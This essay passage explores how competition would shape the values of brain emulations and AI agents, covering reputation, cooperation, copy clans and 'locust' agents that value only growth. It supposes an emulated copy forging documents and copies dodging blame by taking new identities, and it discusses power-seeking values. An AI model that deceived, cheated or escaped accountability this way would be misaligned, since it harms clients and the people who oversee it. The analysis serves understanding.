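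Emulations would probably have more to gain from trade than many AI systems. Millidge worries that an AI devoted entirely to paper clips would have little to offer one devoted to staples. Marta and the people she deals with all want many things, so they can usually find a bargain. Rank is the exception, because she and her rival can't both come first. A strong enough desire for status would therefore undermine one of the conditions for cooperation.

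The need to prevent cheating might disappear if emulations could inspect each other. Shulman suggests that employers could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly. Millidge thinks AI systems might monitor each other so well that deception became almost impossible, and that many human values would then lose their purpose. Marta's emulation would still get angry at cheats, just as people still like sugar, but new kinds of mind would have less reason to develop anger. This depends on inspectors understanding what they see, and nobody can yet use a map of a person's neurons to tell whether that person is honest.

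Communication would be harder for emulations than for the AI systems Millidge has in mind, which could send each other their internal states directly. People's brains are wired differently, so one person's emulation couldn't paste a memory into another's. Differences in speed would also hinder communication. An emulation running a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience a wait of almost 17 hours for a reply that took a human one minute.

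Minds that could merge might not need to cooperate. A mind that cared about staples could join one that cared about paper clips, and the merged mind would care about both in proportion to the original minds' bargaining power. Merging two human brains would be much harder than combining two lists of goals, so early emulations would probably still have to form friendships in order to cooperate.

In Millidge's view, rules like "don't steal" are shortcuts for minds with limited computation. A mind that could always calculate when stealing would benefit it wouldn't need the rule. Running Marta's emulation faster would give it more time to think before each decision, but predicting a hundred other people would still be difficult, especially if they were running faster too.

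### If one copy of Marta cheats

Copying causes the most trouble for reputation. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot govern today's AI agents built on language models. They list eight things that a reputation system needs:

1. The person or agent keeps the same identity.
2. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. The same parties meet repeatedly.
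4. They remember what happened.
5. Others can observe or hear about it.
6. The agent minds having a bad reputation.
7. A new identity is expensive.
8. Others learn from seeing cheats punished.

Language-model agents do badly on this list because an operator can replace the model, instructions or memory behind a name, and can copy or discard an agent for almost nothing. An emulation of Marta would do better because it would behave much the same from day to day and would hate to be in disgrace. But a new identity could be just as easy to get for an emulation as for a language-model agent.

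Hu and colleagues trace all eight requirements to having a body that persists, suffers and is hard to duplicate. They mention patients who reason normally but fail socially because they have lost the bodily feelings that usually guide decisions. A faithful copy of Marta's brain would not have these patients' brain damage, but without a body it might still miss some of the body's signals.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that when an AI causes harm, the first legal problem is identifying which AI did it, which is difficult when AIs can copy, split and merge. Marta's clients would have a similar problem. Suppose a thousand copies of Marta work as lawyers, each making a profit of $10,000 a year, and one copy forges a document for $50,000.

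If clients blame only the copy that committed the forgery, that copy loses its future income. This might deter a copy that expected to work for decades, but one created for a single morning's work has no future income to lose, and a longer-lived one might reappear under another name to escape the blame.

If clients blame the whole clan and its profits fall by 5 per cent for a year, the clan loses $500,000 (1,000 × $10,000 × 0.05), ten times what the forger gained. The clan therefore has a strong reason to police its members. But the forger's share of the loss is only $500, so it is still better off unless it cares about its fellow copies or the clan punishes it.

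Blaming the other copies is partly reasonable, because the forgery is evidence about them. A copy that split from the forger an hour earlier has almost exactly the same character and would probably have given in to the same temptation, but one that split off thirty years earlier has had time to become more honest, or less. Sensible clients would therefore put most of this blame on the copies that split from the forger most recently.

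Holding clans responsible for their members' behaviour could sustain cooperation among copies. Hu and colleagues cite Nowak and Sigmund's result that people will keep helping those with good reputations only if q > c/b, where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit to the person helped, and q is the chance of knowing that person's reputation. If c is 2 and b is 10, q must be above 0.2. If copies change names so often that others recognise only one in ten, q is 0.1 and cooperation collapses. If everyone can identify a copy's clan and judges the copy by the clan's record, q is close to 1, well above the threshold.

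Clans could protect their reputations in ways families can't. Shulman suggests replacing each worker after a short period with a fresh copy of the same saved state, so that its loyalties don't have time to drift. The fresh copy would not remember who cheated its predecessor, so the clan would have to keep records. Shulman also proposes that rival groups enforce treaties with joint teams of inspectors, and regularly return the inspectors to saved states so that they can't pass on secrets.

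### Prestige could return, but sexual desire probably couldn't

Millidge doesn't draw conclusions about status-seeking and sexual desire, but we can infer something about both from his argument.

Competition could bring back something like prestige-seeking even if every emulation had deleted its wish for admiration. Clients would still choose whom to hire, and colleagues would still choose whom to trust. Emulations that started protecting their reputations would get more work and could afford more copies. Others would defer to the most skilled among them, which is roughly what prestige means. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, Hanson expects clans to show off the abilities their members share, while individual emulations show off their identities, abilities and loyalty to their teams. An emulation could therefore care about both its clan's reputation and its own.

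But a good reputation doesn't require a high rank. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, so almost every host can have a good rating at once. Competition would favour a desire to outrank others mainly where a few winners get most of the rewards. Law might be like this if every client could hire a copy of the best lawyer and nobody needed the second best.

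Millidge's argument does not extend to sexual desire. Emulations reproduce by copying, so a population that had lost sexual desire would gain no descendants by recovering it. Affection helps allies stay together, but it can exist without sexual attraction. The closest equivalent to sexual desire might arise if digital minds produced offspring by combining parts of two parents, because selection could then favour being choosy about partners, as it does in animals. Even then, a mind could choose a partner from a list of audited skills without feeling desire.

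Digital minds would therefore have sexual desire only if they inherited it from humans. If every emulation with sexual desire disappeared, it would probably not return unless somebody restored an archived copy.

### Are these the values people want to keep?

One commenter on the talk thought it misleading to call such motives human values. Companies have reputations, make agreements and form alliances, which is useful. But the commenter didn't care about companies for their own sake, and thought a world containing only companies would be dead. A society of machines could likewise have trust and alliances even if no one in it enjoyed having friends.

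Another commenter doubted that competition would produce such specific motives. Evolution could have solved the problem of living in groups in many ways, and another intelligent species might have social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

A third objection is that treating friends well because it is advantageous differs from caring about them. Allies who cooperated for purely strategic reasons would betray each other as soon as betrayal became advantageous.

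This objection applies strongly to AI systems that started with no feelings for each other, but much less to a faithful emulation of Marta, which would want admiration for its own sake from the start. The objection also limits what we can infer about prestige, because emulations that had deleted the desire for admiration and then learned that reputation was useful might want a good name only as a means to other things, as Marta wants her parking space.

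This could change if clients could see into lawyers' minds. They would presumably prefer a lawyer who would be ashamed to cheat over one who had only calculated that cheating was not currently worthwhile. Lawyers who sincerely cared about their reputation would then win business. That concern wouldn't have to include vanity, since clients want an honest lawyer more than one who loves being admired.

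Even sincere cooperation may not extend to the weak. People learned to cooperate with others who could help or hurt them. One reader pointed to how humans have treated other species. In a society of emulations, the weak might include slow retirees, copies made for a single morning, and any remaining biological humans. Marta's emulation would still feel sorry for them because it would have inherited her pity. But if pity for the powerless disappeared, competition would be unlikely to bring it back.

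In his reply to critics, Millidge mostly agreed with them. He said that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but doesn't always. He still thinks cooperation could arise in a wide range of circumstances, though it might exclude humans and might not match what we now call good. His argument is therefore a good answer to anyone certain that competition destroys all human values, but it doesn't establish how likely those values are to survive.

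Millidge also argued in the talk that our values would be no safer without competitive pressure, because motives would then drift at random and most random changes are bad. A critic agreed but thought competition was no more trustworthy, arguing that no natural force reliably produces goodness.

### What good values might cost

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the same question in a talk in July 2025. He distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first is a competition, such as an arms race, that every competitor would rather avoid and that they could end with an agreement they all trusted. The second, which he considers harder, is that good values might be a disadvantage even when everybody bargains sensibly.

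Carlsmith thinks good values may well put an agent at a competitive disadvantage, although some people hope it could do whatever its ruthless rivals do and use the resources it wins for better ends. An agent that refuses to lie or cheat has fewer options, and one that protects frail biological humans gives its enemies something to threaten. His most extreme example of a rival is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Nobody could bargain with it to slow down, because it wants nothing else.

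Shulman's superorganisms illustrate such a disadvantage. Their members would willingly work as what Hanson calls spurs, which are copied from an emulation at its most alert and deleted after one short job. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times. An emulation that objected to being deleted would struggle to compete, even if it cared little about sex or status. But an emulation could accept deletion and still have Marta's ambition during its hour of work.

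Carlsmith also suggests that competition pushes agents towards valuing useful things, such as power and resources, for their own sake. If he is right, the desire for power could strengthen among emulations while the desire for sex weakened. But a mind that wanted power and didn't care what others thought of it would have only part of Marta's ambition.

Millidge isn't sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would need to be very intelligent, and consciousness might come with intelligence. Still, he thinks the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, even though whoever imposed them might become a tyrant.

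Some people expect competition to stop shaping values once digital minds can make their descendants share their goals exactly. Others think competition may always shape values, because checking a successor's goals takes effort, and a mind that cares little about what its successors want can skip the checks. Exact copies of Marta's emulation would need little checking, but improved versions would need more. A change that made them better lawyers might also weaken their desires, and in the hormone experiments such a loss took weeks to appear.

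Suppose each improvement raises earnings by 5 per cent. A careful clan tests each one for three months and makes four a year, while a hasty clan makes one every month. After a year the careful clan's earnings have grown by 22 per cent and the hasty clan's by 80 per cent. Within a few years the careful clan could be far behind. But checking might take much less time once someone had worked out a reliable method, and a clan that survived until then could keep its values with little delay.

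Minds could keep different designs even under continued competition. Animals still carry traits that appeared hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since, partly because later traits came to depend on them. Sexual desire could persist for a similar reason. If Marta's brain links mating with aggression, as a male mouse's does, removing her sexual desire could affect other motives that her clan needs. A clan in a hurry might find it easier to leave the desire in place.
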